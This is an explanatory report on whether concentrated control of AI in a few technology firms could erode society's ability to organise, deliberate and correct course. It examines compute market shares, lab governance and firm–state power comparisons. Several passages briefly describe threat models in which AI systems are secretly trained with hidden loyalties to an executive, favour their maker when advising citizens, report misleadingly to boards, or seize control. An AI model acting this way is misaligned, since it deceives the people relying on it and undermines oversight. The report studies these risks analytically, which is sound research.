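# Concentrated power in technology firms and the loss of society's capacity to respond, as a catastrophic risk

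## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Concentrated power in technology firms is one of several catastrophic risks that researchers associate with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They worry that a few firms will come to control a technology on which everyone else depends, while the rest of the population becomes less able to organise, work out together what is going on, and change direction when something goes wrong. Such a society would have no good way to stop a bad decision, and some bad decisions could cause global or irreversible harm.

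Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, gives a fictional example in *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. By 2032 an American company, Apex AI, wants to merge with a rival, and the merged firm would control 60% of the computing capacity behind the country's AI systems. The president proposes to block the deal. Economic models that run on Apex's technology predict collapse and China pulling ahead. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers, most of which the two companies built, and get the answer that the merger serves the national interest. The proposal is quietly dropped. The president still holds office and citizens can still object, but they have no advice from anyone without a stake in the merger.

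### Power, agency and the capacity to respond

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs described power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. They adapted this from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance". Weber's wording ties power to overcoming opposition, but the word "including" extends the newer definition to cases where nobody resists. Under that definition, a firm that sets the default behaviour of a product with a billion users has power even though it may face no resistance, because the users do not notice the decision or have come to want what suits the firm.

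Philosophers have long disagreed about whether power means getting other people to do what one wants ("power-over") or being able to act ("power-to"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* describes the dispute as deep and seemingly intractable. The argument about technology firms relies on both senses. A company gains power-to when a small staff with many AI systems can do what once took a hundred thousand employees. This becomes power-over once other people depend on the results or the company no longer needs their help.

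Agency is the corresponding idea for individuals. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) follows the economist Amartya Sen in treating it as a person's capacity to pursue goals that he or she values. Agency is concentrated when only a few people or organisations can make and carry out the decisions that shape everyone's future. This is different from inequality of wealth. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined an enlightened welfare state whose citizens live comfortably on handouts but lack proper representation. Those citizens have suffered disempowerment, which means losing any meaningful influence over the decisions that shape their lives.

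A single person rarely has much power against a large firm or a government. Ordinary people get most of their power from acting with others. *The Grammar of Social Power* (2021) counts this as power in its own right, a capacity to bring about outcomes with other people's assistance, through deliberate joint action or looser coordination. A population's collective capacity to respond is its ability to act together in these ways when something goes wrong. This includes organising, deliberating and correcting course. Organising means finding others with the same interest and acting together, for example in a union or a boycott. Deliberating means establishing shared facts and arguing about what to do. Correcting course means noticing a harmful development and changing or stopping it through law, markets, protest or other public means.

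Damage to one of these capacities tends to spread. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a world full of persuasive AI systems in which people no longer know whom to trust and retreat into ideological enclaves. People who share no facts find it hard to cooperate, so when deliberation fails, organising fails too. Organising also works because people have leverage, meaning things they can withhold, such as their labour, taxes, custom, obedience or votes. The powerful could safely ignore even a well-informed and united public if it had nothing to withhold.

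### When concentration counts as extreme

Stead and Hobbs call AI-driven concentration of power extreme when AI lets a single actor or a small group gain enough power (economic, political, military, or over what people know and believe) to severely disempower most people, and when the result is "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". They intend the term for something much worse than the concentration of power that already exists. Every society concentrates power to some degree, and according to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, while over two billion live in electoral democracies.

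Stead and Hobbs break this definition into acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment. An actor can acquire power by having sole access to the best models, or to the chips and data centres that run them. It can also acquire power by profiting more than everyone else from systems that are open to all. Their example is a developer that sells its AI widely and still captures almost all of the economic benefit. Disempowerment follows when, for example, a firm resists regulation and dictates terms to governments and industries that cannot do without its services. This arrangement becomes entrenched when outsiders can no longer contest it, perhaps because people no longer know how to run society without the firm's systems.

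The definition requires all three parts. A firm that gains a commanding lead but loses it to a competitor the following year has acquired power without entrenching it. Such a demanding definition is sensible for an extreme risk, but its second part is ambiguous. Stead and Hobbs write that the actor needs to *use* its power to disempower the majority, which suggests intent. Yet their list of mechanisms includes the large-scale displacement of labour income, which a company could cause just by selling a good product to willing employers. This report uses the broader reading, in which people can lose their influence as a side effect of somebody else's ordinary business.

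### The argument in five premises

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Control over advanced technology, AI above all, gathers in a few firms.
2. States cannot reliably check those firms.
3. People's capacity to organise, deliberate and correct course declines.
4. Harmful decisions then go uncorrected.
5. Some of those decisions are catastrophic or irreversible.

The fourth premise depends on both the second and the third, because a mistake stands only if the state and the public both fail to correct it. A state that can restrain the firms might correct a mistake even if its citizens are passive, and an alert, organised public might force a reluctant government to act. Modest doubts about the five premises also add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about 33% (0.8⁵). At 90% each, the figure is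 59%. These figures show how much the conclusion's probability shifts with small changes in confidence in each premise, and are not estimates of the real risk.

One objection is that almost nobody wants extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now and would lose out to a rival, so they would join forces to prevent it. Hadshar agrees that most people share this interest, but she argues in the interview with 80,000 Hours that they can only join forces against something they can see. Society's ability to understand events might erode, she says, either because technology changes too fast to follow or because powerful actors deliberately confuse matters. Much of the disagreement is about whether the public and its institutions will recognise the danger early enough to act on their shared interest in avoiding it.

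The argument is also a forecast about future systems. Hadshar said in an interview that if AI never advanced beyond its current level, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. She worries about AI that can do most or all human work, because small groups could then carry out very large projects without the consent of the many people whose cooperation they need today.

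### Neither a coup nor a machine takeover

Two better-known scenarios resemble this one. The first requires a small group to seize power deliberately. In Hadshar's example, a chief executive has the company's AI systems trained with secret loyalties, so that they appear to behave normally while serving the executive's interests, then waits until governments and armies rely on them. The second requires AI systems to pursue goals their makers never intended and seize control to achieve them.

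The five premises don't require a single culprit or an acute event. The philosopher Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, borrows a classification that separates misuse and accidents from systemic harm, which comes from the actions of many agents and has no such culprit or event behind it. His account of how society could lose its capacity to respond mostly describes systemic harm. In it, rising inequality causes unrest, which weakens the state. Institutions that have just dealt with one emergency have less capacity to handle the next. Wealthy people, who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, notice less of the damage and have less reason to address it. Disinformation and rapid change make it harder to agree on what the problem is. Malicious actors might contribute to some of this, but most of it could happen without them.

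Hadshar's picture of American politics in such a world is similar. Elections continue, but parties increasingly select candidates using AI systems operated by large technology companies, and the systems favour candidates who approve of those companies. Few people have jobs, so candidates compete to offer the best state handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. By then, a few oligarchs control foreign policy and investment. In this scenario, no one has to stage a coup, and the AI systems may work exactly as their owners wish.

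These boundaries are blurry. 80,000 Hours restricts its profile to power held by humans, but concedes that many scenarios would mix human and AI control and that the profile overlaps heavily with work on *gradual disempowerment*, the idea that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them. One scenario can also make another more likely. Bales points out that an AI system already running much of a powerful organisation's business could seize control more easily than one that starts with nothing, and that a confused and divided society would be worse at stopping it. He claims only that a takeover is more plausible under these conditions, not that they are an independent reason to expect one.

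### A pathway to catastrophe, or a condition that makes others worse

A risk is catastrophic if it threatens harm on a global scale. It is existential if it threatens what the philosopher Toby Ord calls "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction and a permanent dystopian dictatorship would both qualify.

Concentrated power can be a pathway, meaning that the concentration itself becomes the catastrophe. Bales takes this view of extreme cases, arguing that a world permanently controlled by totalitarian states or monopolistic corporations would probably contain widespread suffering and would almost certainly fall short of the best futures open to humanity. The weakening of society's capacity to respond is instead a risk factor, a condition that causes no catastrophe by itself but makes other catastrophes more likely or harder to stop. In a note to the same paper, Bales remarks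 that it could leave people more exposed to dangers with other origins, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. He uses Covid to illustrate how limited this capacity is, since at its worst the pandemic left British health services with little to spare for anything else. Several harms arriving together can therefore do more damage than the same harms would do separately.

The two claims call for different evidence. The pathway claim requires showing that concentrated power could last, which is hard to prove of any human arrangement. The risk-factor claim requires only a weakened response and some independent danger, so a temporary loss of capacity at the wrong moment would be enough. That makes it easier to support, but concentration might also reduce some dangers. A sole AI developer would have no rivals to race against and so less reason to skimp on safety. 80,000 Hours considers it unclear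 whether the overall effect on other AI risks is good or bad. Bales calls all of his pathways speculative and claims only that they are plausible enough to deserve study.

### Where the argument comes from

The oldest form of the argument is a worry that social media platforms act as a kind of private government. The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on technology and society, argued that the users of a platform such as Facebook are less like customers than like citizens of a virtual society, because they pay nothing and keep their own records for the company's use. It said that the companies had privatised the public sphere and were competing with governments and the press for authority over how people behave. The essay attributes this to a business model that depends on collecting data and steering behaviour, and it denies that the companies could simply have chosen a gentler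 strategy. Its main evidence is that about a third of humanity logged in to Facebook every month in 2020. This shows reach, which is weaker than control, and the same essay describes how the Chinese government subdued its own technology companies, so at least one state could check them. Marietje Schaake made a related case in her book *The Tech Coup*, which describes companies taking on roles that governments normally fill, according to Stanford HAI's piece of the same name. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that a few companies and their billionaire owners can decide unilaterally how information flows in democracies.

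Hendrycks and colleagues, who research AI safety, gave concentration of power its own section in their survey of catastrophic risks, under malicious use and next to bioterrorism. They feared that governments trying to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists might overcorrect by confining it to a trusted minority, which might then use it to lock in its own rule. They added that corporations that control powerful AI could "entirely drown out the voices of citizens".

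Hadshar's profile grouped these strands into three dynamics. *Power grabs* are seizures of existing institutions with the help of AI. *Economic forces* could make some actors so rich that they can sway those institutions or bypass them. *Epistemic interference* is the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and coordinate in their own interests. It can be deliberate or accidental. For example, an AI adviser may favour its maker because someone trained it to, or because no one thought about how its training might skew it. She worries most about these dynamics combining, since wealth buys political influence and people who don't understand what is happening are easier to deprive of both.

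Hadshar reports in the profile that specialists disagree about which of these dynamics matters most. She lists further disagreements in *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post that introduced it. Some people worry most about a chief executive, others about a head of state. Some fear rule by one person or a handful, while others would be almost as alarmed by a few thousand people with unchecked power. Hadshar calls her account a "waymarker" rather than a consensus view. She found epistemic interference the least studied part, with surprisingly little concrete analysis. She suspects that it has an early point of no return, because people who can no longer make sense of events will probably lose every other contest.

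## Why does control over AI gather in a few firms, and how far has it gone?

The first of the argument's five premises is that control over AI gathers in a few firms. Several mechanisms encourage this, and most stem from the cost of building the best systems.

### Why large developers have an advantage

A developer *trains* a model by adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until it performs well on very large amounts of data. It then runs the finished model to answer customers' requests, which is called *inference*. Both stages need compute (computing hardware and processing capacity). In February 2026, *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, reported that compute accounts for most of what AI companies spend. Inference costs rise with the number of users, but research and training costs are fixed, because a model costs the same to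 develop whether a thousand people use it or a billion.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, serves around a billion users, split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies it spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025, or $8 per user. A rival with 10 million users would need to recover $800 from each to pay for the same research. Research costs also keep growing, since Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has increased about fivefold a year since 2020.

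Companies that follow the leaders can spend less on development. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A competitor that learns which experiments worked can skip many of the failures.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), a review of existing research, describes a loop that turns fixed costs into a lasting advantage. Compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers and outside developers, and the revenue pays for the next generation of compute. Large firms can also reserve scarce capacity years ahead. But the loop does not always favour the firm with the most compute. Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, yet Epoch AI calculated in February 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue could overtake OpenAI's by the middle of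 the year. Investors can also break the loop by paying for a challenger's chips before its revenue can cover them.

Google has a further advantage because it operates at nearly every stage. It designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), runs the data centres that house them, trains the Gemini models and shows AI answers in its search engine. Economists call this vertical integration. Marciniak accepts that it can reduce costs and give customers a more coherent service. It also makes leaving expensive for customers who have adapted their data, security, work routines and staff skills to one company's products. A developer that only makes models has to rent its compute from companies that often sell competing models.

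AI chips have network effects, meaning that each new user makes the product more valuable to the others. Programmers write for CUDA, the programming platform of the chip designer Nvidia, because most customers own Nvidia chips, and customers buy Nvidia chips because so much software already runs on them. Data can produce a similar loop. *Agentic Inequality* describes how a dominant firm could use its private data to build better AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for people, and so attract more users and collect more data. The evidence that this loop matters much for today's models is weak. Developers with far fewer users than OpenAI release models that trail the best by only months, which would be difficult if quality depended mainly on huge amounts of user data. Agents may be different, since records of people completing complicated tasks are scarcer than ordinary text.

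The most speculative mechanism is the automation of AI research. Stead and Hobbs distinguish a lead that builds gradually from one that opens suddenly because a laboratory's systems have begun to improve their successors. Suppose two firms follow the same path four months apart, and automation makes research ten times faster for each firm once that firm reaches a certain point on the path. The follower would still be four months behind, but the leader would make as much progress in those four months as used to take more than three years. A delay that hardly matters to a customer choosing a chatbot could then matter a great deal to an army or a competitor. The delay would grow if the leader kept its best models for its own use, and shrink if its methods leaked.

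Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. This measures how much they use the tools, and is only weak evidence of how much faster they make discoveries. Experiments also need chips, so a laboratory with ten times as many automated researchers but no additional data centres would soon have most of them idle for lack of hardware. If so, automation would strengthen the firms that already own or rent the most compute, but their lead would grow more slowly than the number of automated researchers.

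### How concentrated each layer is

The bottom of the AI supply chain has the fewest firms. Stead and Hobbs report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, a widely repeated industry estimate. They also report that Nvidia, which designs chips but does not manufacture them, had 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026. Measured by computing power, Nvidia's share is lower, at just over 60%, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's sales data. Both figures can be right if Nvidia earns more per unit of computing power than its rivals. Its share may be falling. Epoch found that the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom, Google's supplier, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

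Nvidia in turn depends on a few buyers. According to Epoch AI's account of how it estimates chip ownership, Nvidia has disclosed several times that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Those customers are mostly *hyperscalers*, the companies with the largest networks of data centres. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The world total was growing about threefold a year, so the five companies' combined compute grew even faster.

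A standard way to turn such shares into one number is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each s is one firm's market share in per cent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Because the shares are squared, one firm with 50% adds five times as much to the score as five firms with 10% each do together.

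The table applies the index to the ownership of AI compute. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figure for each company in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

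| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1 | 5% | 25 |
| All five | 14.25 | 71.25% | 1,239 |

The remaining 29% adds almost nothing to the index if many small owners share it, and about 140 if companies of Oracle's size hold all of it, so the total is between 1,240 and 1,380. The American antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, so the ownership of AI compute is below that threshold. Chips are well above it, since Nvidia's 60% of computing power contributes 3,600 on its own and TSMC's 90% of advanced manufacturing contributes 8,100.

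Amazon, Microsoft and Google together own about 55% of AI compute by Epoch's figures, so Stead and Hobbs overstate their share when they write that the three control over two-thirds.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, so a firm's use of compute can differ greatly from what it owns. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, 0.6 million. The order at the top is uncertain because Google DeepMind's range, 1 million to 2.5 million, overlaps most of OpenAI's.

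Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that these five developers together used probably under half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10% to 15%. Google and Meta use much of the rest to choose advertisements, recommend content and improve search, and cloud companies rent capacity to customers of every kind, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. This is evidence against the claim that a few laboratories already control AI as a whole. The five developers' share could still rise, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world's and the hyperscalers could move more of their own capacity to frontier work.

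Three developers receive most of what companies spend on language models, if the best-known figures are even roughly right. In a survey at the end of 2025, Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of this spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it is a poor source for the exact percentages.

Competition authorities and economists disagree more about where these facts lead than about the facts themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports early signs of dynamism but expects the structural risks to competition to grow. In its work on AI infrastructure, it finds high concentration and high barriers to entry throughout the chain from chips to cloud services.

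### Fast followers, falling prices and developers abroad

Much of the evidence against lasting concentration concerns how quickly other developers catch up. The clearest example is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of these models trailed the best closed models by about four months. The gap is wider in cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as the leading open model.

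A lag of a few months means that no company can keep a given capability to itself for long. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back. *Agentic Inequality* argues that open weights move the barrier to entry without removing it, because people still need hardware and expertise to run a model well. The supply of new open models also depends on a fairly small group of developers who keep paying for training and giving away the results. If they stopped, the lag would immediately begin to grow, even though existing models would remain available.

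The lead among closed models is narrow too. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines results from many tests into a single score. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. On software engineering alone, the Anthropic model was ahead by three points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had led the general index in late 2025. The largest AI data centre has also belonged to different firms at different times, including SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, according to Epoch AI.

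This turnover is good evidence that no single firm has won yet, but it is weaker evidence against concentration in general, because the lead has passed among the same few firms. A newcomer that reached the top without a hyperscaler's money or data centres would be stronger evidence against concentration.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance drops by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. *Agentic Inequality* suggests that cheap agents could become "good enough" for most purposes, particularly if further improvements make little difference to everyday tasks. That seems plausible for filling in a form or comparing prices. In a negotiation, however, the result depends on how an agent compares with the one on the other side, so a consumer's agent could improve every year and still lose if the company's agent stayed ahead. *Agentic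 Inequality* cites studies in which a more sophisticated corporate agent consistently beat a consumer's agent.

Developers outside the United States have much less hardware. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. Trade records are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia, but Epoch doubts that smuggling could close a gap of millions of chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks as the world's largest. The United States also accounted for 75.7% of the world's spending on AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026, compared with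 8.7% for China and a little under 6% ($5.1 billion) for Western Europe, according to the market-research firm IDC (2026).

China's progress is still strong evidence against explaining control over AI by hardware alone. Z.ai has produced a model within months of the frontier, even though China has a small fraction of America's chips. The shortage may matter more when a developer has to serve hundreds of millions of people or run thousands of automated researchers, since both take far more compute than publishing a good model. Europe has a serious developer in the French company Mistral, and some European governments want to depend less on American suppliers. Denmark, for example, is looking to move AI and other work away from American providers, according to Network World. So far these efforts have given customers alternatives but haven't created another group of firms comparable to the hyperscalers.

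### Who can decide inside the firms

Market share is measured by company, so it doesn't show how many people control each one. That depends on who can start a training run, release a model, or pause either one. Executives make most of these decisions, but a board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, and whoever elects the board can replace the directors.

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and holds a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Other investors own most of the company but cannot outvote him. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Google's parent, Alphabet, although neither is its chief executive. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which acquired his AI company. Founder control could help in a crisis, since a founder with a secure majority can pause a profitable model without fearing a shareholder revolt. But it also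 means no one inside the company can force a pause that the founder opposes.

Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the operating company's directors, though it received only about a quarter of the shares. The operating company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The foundation's safety committee can also order the company to halt a release, under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorney general of Delaware. On paper, this is one of the more direct checks at any large developer. The foundation's independence from the company is less clear, because almost the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began.

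Anthropic is a public benefit corporation as well. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who hold no shares in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The trustees do not approve individual models, so they affect a release only through the directors they choose. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Unlike Meta, both companies have given some authority to people who do not profit directly from a launch. But both are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance its purposes, so the users and workers it is supposed to consider cannot sue.

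Legal authority may also have little effect if employees refuse to cooperate. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal authority to remove him, but the company would have been worth very little without its staff. Employee power is not always a safeguard, since in this case it defeated the body meant to oversee the chief executive. But it could just as easily stop a chief executive who wanted to do something most employees found intolerable.

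AI could take away the power that staff have to check a company's leaders. Stead and Hobbs point out that leaders have always had to rely on boards and senior executives, and that loyal AI systems might let a leader carry out decisions directly. A large training run involves many engineers, security staff and managers, any of whom can ask what it is for, refuse to help, warn a director or talk to a journalist. If AI systems do most of their work, fewer people need to know about the project and fewer can delay it by leaving. The board keeps its legal powers, but it may learn about the project from systems that report to the executive the board is meant to supervise.

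This outcome depends on how companies set up the systems. A developer could keep records that executives cannot alter, give directors their own AI auditors, and train its AI to refuse certain orders no matter who gives them. Such a company might be easier to supervise than one in which managers can hide things from the board. The danger comes from replacing staff who have their own consciences and careers with systems that obey one person. An executive who wanted fewer obstacles would have a reason to make that change.

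### Whether rivalry spreads decisions or only profits

Competition gives customers influence over price and quality, because they can switch if one developer charges too much or makes its chatbot worse. They have much less influence over what the industry builds. Someone who wants slower development, or wants no company to build a particular kind of system, cannot express that by switching from OpenAI to Google, and people who aren't customers cannot even switch. Each of several competing companies can also release something new without the others being able to stop it. This may or may not be safer than having a single developer, but it leaves the main decisions to the boards, founders and chief executives of a handful of companies, probably a few dozen people.

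AI companies also rent compute from their rivals. Anthropic rents it from Amazon and Google, which develop their own models, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceXAI. Google rents capacity from SpaceX too. These suppliers could raise prices, set conditions or decline to renew a contract. No single competitor controls Anthropic this way, because Anthropic has several suppliers and they need customers to fill their expensive data centres. Still, fewer companies could keep operating without their rivals than the number of models on sale suggests. Marciniak makes the same point about products that appear independent but rely on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

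The OECD warns that agreements between companies at the same level of the supply chain can encourage them to share information or collude. It considers this risk relatively low at the leading edge, where technology changes quickly and one firm often has a much larger market share than the rest. Even without an agreement, companies can reach the same decision because each expects the others to go ahead.

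Marciniak argues that private power over people's rights is most dangerous when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and the people affected have no effective way to get those decisions reviewed. These conditions are a more useful test than the number of competitors, because competition mainly helps with the second. If one of ten AI providers closed a customer's account without explanation, the customer could try the other nine but would still have no right to an explanation from any of them.

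## Are these firms richer or stronger than states?

A government could give that customer a right to an explanation by passing a law and fining any provider that ignored it. The argument's second premise is that states cannot reliably check the largest technology firms in this way. Whether these firms are now richer than countries, as people often say in defending this premise, depends on the country and on what one counts.

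### What market value leaves out

The most popular comparison is between a company's market value, which is a stock, and a country's gross domestic product (GDP), which is a flow. Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025, which is roughly Germany's GDP. That market value is the price investors would pay today for all the profits they expect Nvidia ever to make, while Germany's GDP is the value of everything the country produces in one year.

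A textbook formula shows how different the two quantities are. If a company will make a profit of F next year, investors want a yearly return of r, and they expect profits to grow at a rate of g, then the company is worth

V = F / (r − g)

If a company earns $150 billion a year in profit, and investors require an 8% return and expect profit to grow 5% a year, its market value is $150 billion / (0.08 − 0.05), or $5 trillion. That is about the same as Germany's GDP, but Germany produces that much every year, while the company earns $150 billion. If investors cut their growth forecast to 4%, the company's value drops to $3.75 trillion, even though it has lost no staff, factories or customers.

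Nvidia looks much smaller relative to Germany if we compare its annual sales, rather than its market value, with annual GDP. Its sales were about $216 billion in the year to January 2026, or 4% of German GDP. Even that figure overstates Nvidia's relative size, because GDP counts only the value added at each stage of production, while sales include the cost of the chips Nvidia buys from its manufacturers.

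### Revenue, investment and computing power

It is better to compare a company's revenue with a government's, since both are money received in a year. Amazon took in about $717 billion in 2025. That is more than the Dutch public sector collects (a little under $600 billion) and less than Spain's does (about $800 billion). The American federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in its 2025 fiscal year, about seven times as much as Amazon.

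Revenue overstates what a retailer is free to spend, because it has to buy most of what it sells. Amazon's profit for the year was about $78 billion. But even the profits of some technology firms exceed the government revenue of poorer countries. Alphabet made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, more than five times what Kenya's government raises in a year.

Technology firms look strongest when their investment is compared with state spending. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta expected to spend $125 billion to $145 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026. The top of that range is about double its 2025 figure. *Meta plans to spend $145 billion this year* (Hong, 2026) compares the $145 billion with countries' military spending in 2025, as estimated by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Only the United States ($954 billion), China ($336 billion)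 and Russia ($190 billion) spent more. Germany came fourth with $113 billion, which is less than even the bottom of Meta's range.

This is good evidence that one company can direct an enormous amount of money at a single aim, but it is a poor measure of strength. Much of a defence budget pays soldiers, who earn far less in China or Russia than in Germany, so dollar figures understate those countries' armies. Meta also eventually has to earn back what it spends. Fortune reported that Meta's shares fell more than 6% in after-hours trading when the company raised its spending forecast. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote the other shareholders, but he cannot raise taxes, as a state can, if the data centres fail to earn a return.

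States have fallen furthest behind technology firms in computing power. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that companies' share of the total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The exact share is uncertain because their data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and would miss secret government machines. Epoch AI's newer figure of 71% for the five hyperscalers, which leaves 29% for governments and all other companies, supports the same conclusion.

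JUPITER, which Germany inaugurated in September 2025 as Europe's fastest supercomputer, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation. At the end of that year, Google owned the equivalent of 5 million H100s, roughly two hundred times as many. The US Department of Energy has announced a much larger system, with 100,000 newer chips, but Nvidia and Oracle are building it. Expertise has also moved to industry. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022.

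The claim that firms are richer than states therefore holds for most of the world's countries, if "richer" means having more money to invest or more AI compute. It fails for the United States and China on revenue and military spending, and for the larger European economies on revenue. These exceptions are few but important, because nearly all of the leading AI developers have their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States or China. Unlike Kenya's government, the governments of those two countries can match the companies they deal with.

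### Authority that money doesn't buy

States also have powers that a firm lacks, however rich it is. A legislature can change the rules a company operates under, including those that make it a company. Tax authorities can take part of its income without offering anything specific in return. Courts can freeze its assets or void its contracts, and police can search its offices and arrest its executives. A company needs a court to force a debtor to pay.

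Firms can resist states by refusing to sell, threatening to leave a country, hiring better lawyers than the government can afford, lobbying, or switching off a service the state depends on. *Silicon Sovereigns* describes government lawyers as "hopelessly outgunned" when they try to apply antitrust and intellectual property law to technology companies. Refusal is a serious threat when the state has no substitute. But all of these methods rely on property and contract rights that some state enforces.

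The legal scholar Cohen is more pessimistic. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, she argues that the usual tools of economic regulation barely constrain the founders who control the biggest platforms. She attributes their power partly to inventive corporate law, which lets them grow without becoming more accountable, and partly to their running infrastructure that billions of people cannot avoid. She might be right about existing regulation, but a determined state might still be able to constrain them, since legislatures can rewrite corporate law. Disputes between states and firms are better evidence of which is stronger.

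### The East India Company and Ant

*Silicon Sovereigns* compares today's technology firms with the English East India Company, which it says controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army. The trade figure is often repeated but hard to verify. The Company certainly had an army, which by 1803 numbered around 200,000 soldiers, more than the British army.

Parliament wanted control over how the East India Company governed its Indian territories, and a share of the revenue. The Company had soldiers, money and many supporters in Parliament who owned its stock. Parliament controlled the Company's charter, and it gained more leverage in 1772, when the Company ran short of cash and asked for a loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 set up a governor-general and council to supervise the Company's rule in India. Ten years later, the Company's supporters, with the king's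 help, defeated a bill to hand its affairs to outside commissioners. But Pitt's India Act of 1784 put its political decisions under a government board. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on most Indian trade in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. The Crown took over its territories and army in 1858, after the Indian rebellion of 1857.

Parliament prevailed, but it took 85 years. Before the first of these laws, a famine in Bengal had killed millions of people, by most estimates, while the Company continued to collect land tax. When the Company's rule ended, the people of India came under another unelected ruler. The precedent shows that a state can eventually subdue a company that has an army, but that the people under the company's rule may gain very little.

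China's government moved much faster against Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with the online retailer Alibaba. Ant arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people, mostly with banks' money, and regulators wanted it to hold more capital and accept supervision more like a bank's. Ant had influential investors and was about to raise at least $34 billion in the largest share sale ever. In October 2020 Jack Ma, who controlled Ant and had co-founded Alibaba, publicly accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and criticised the regulators. Ten days later the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was to begin.

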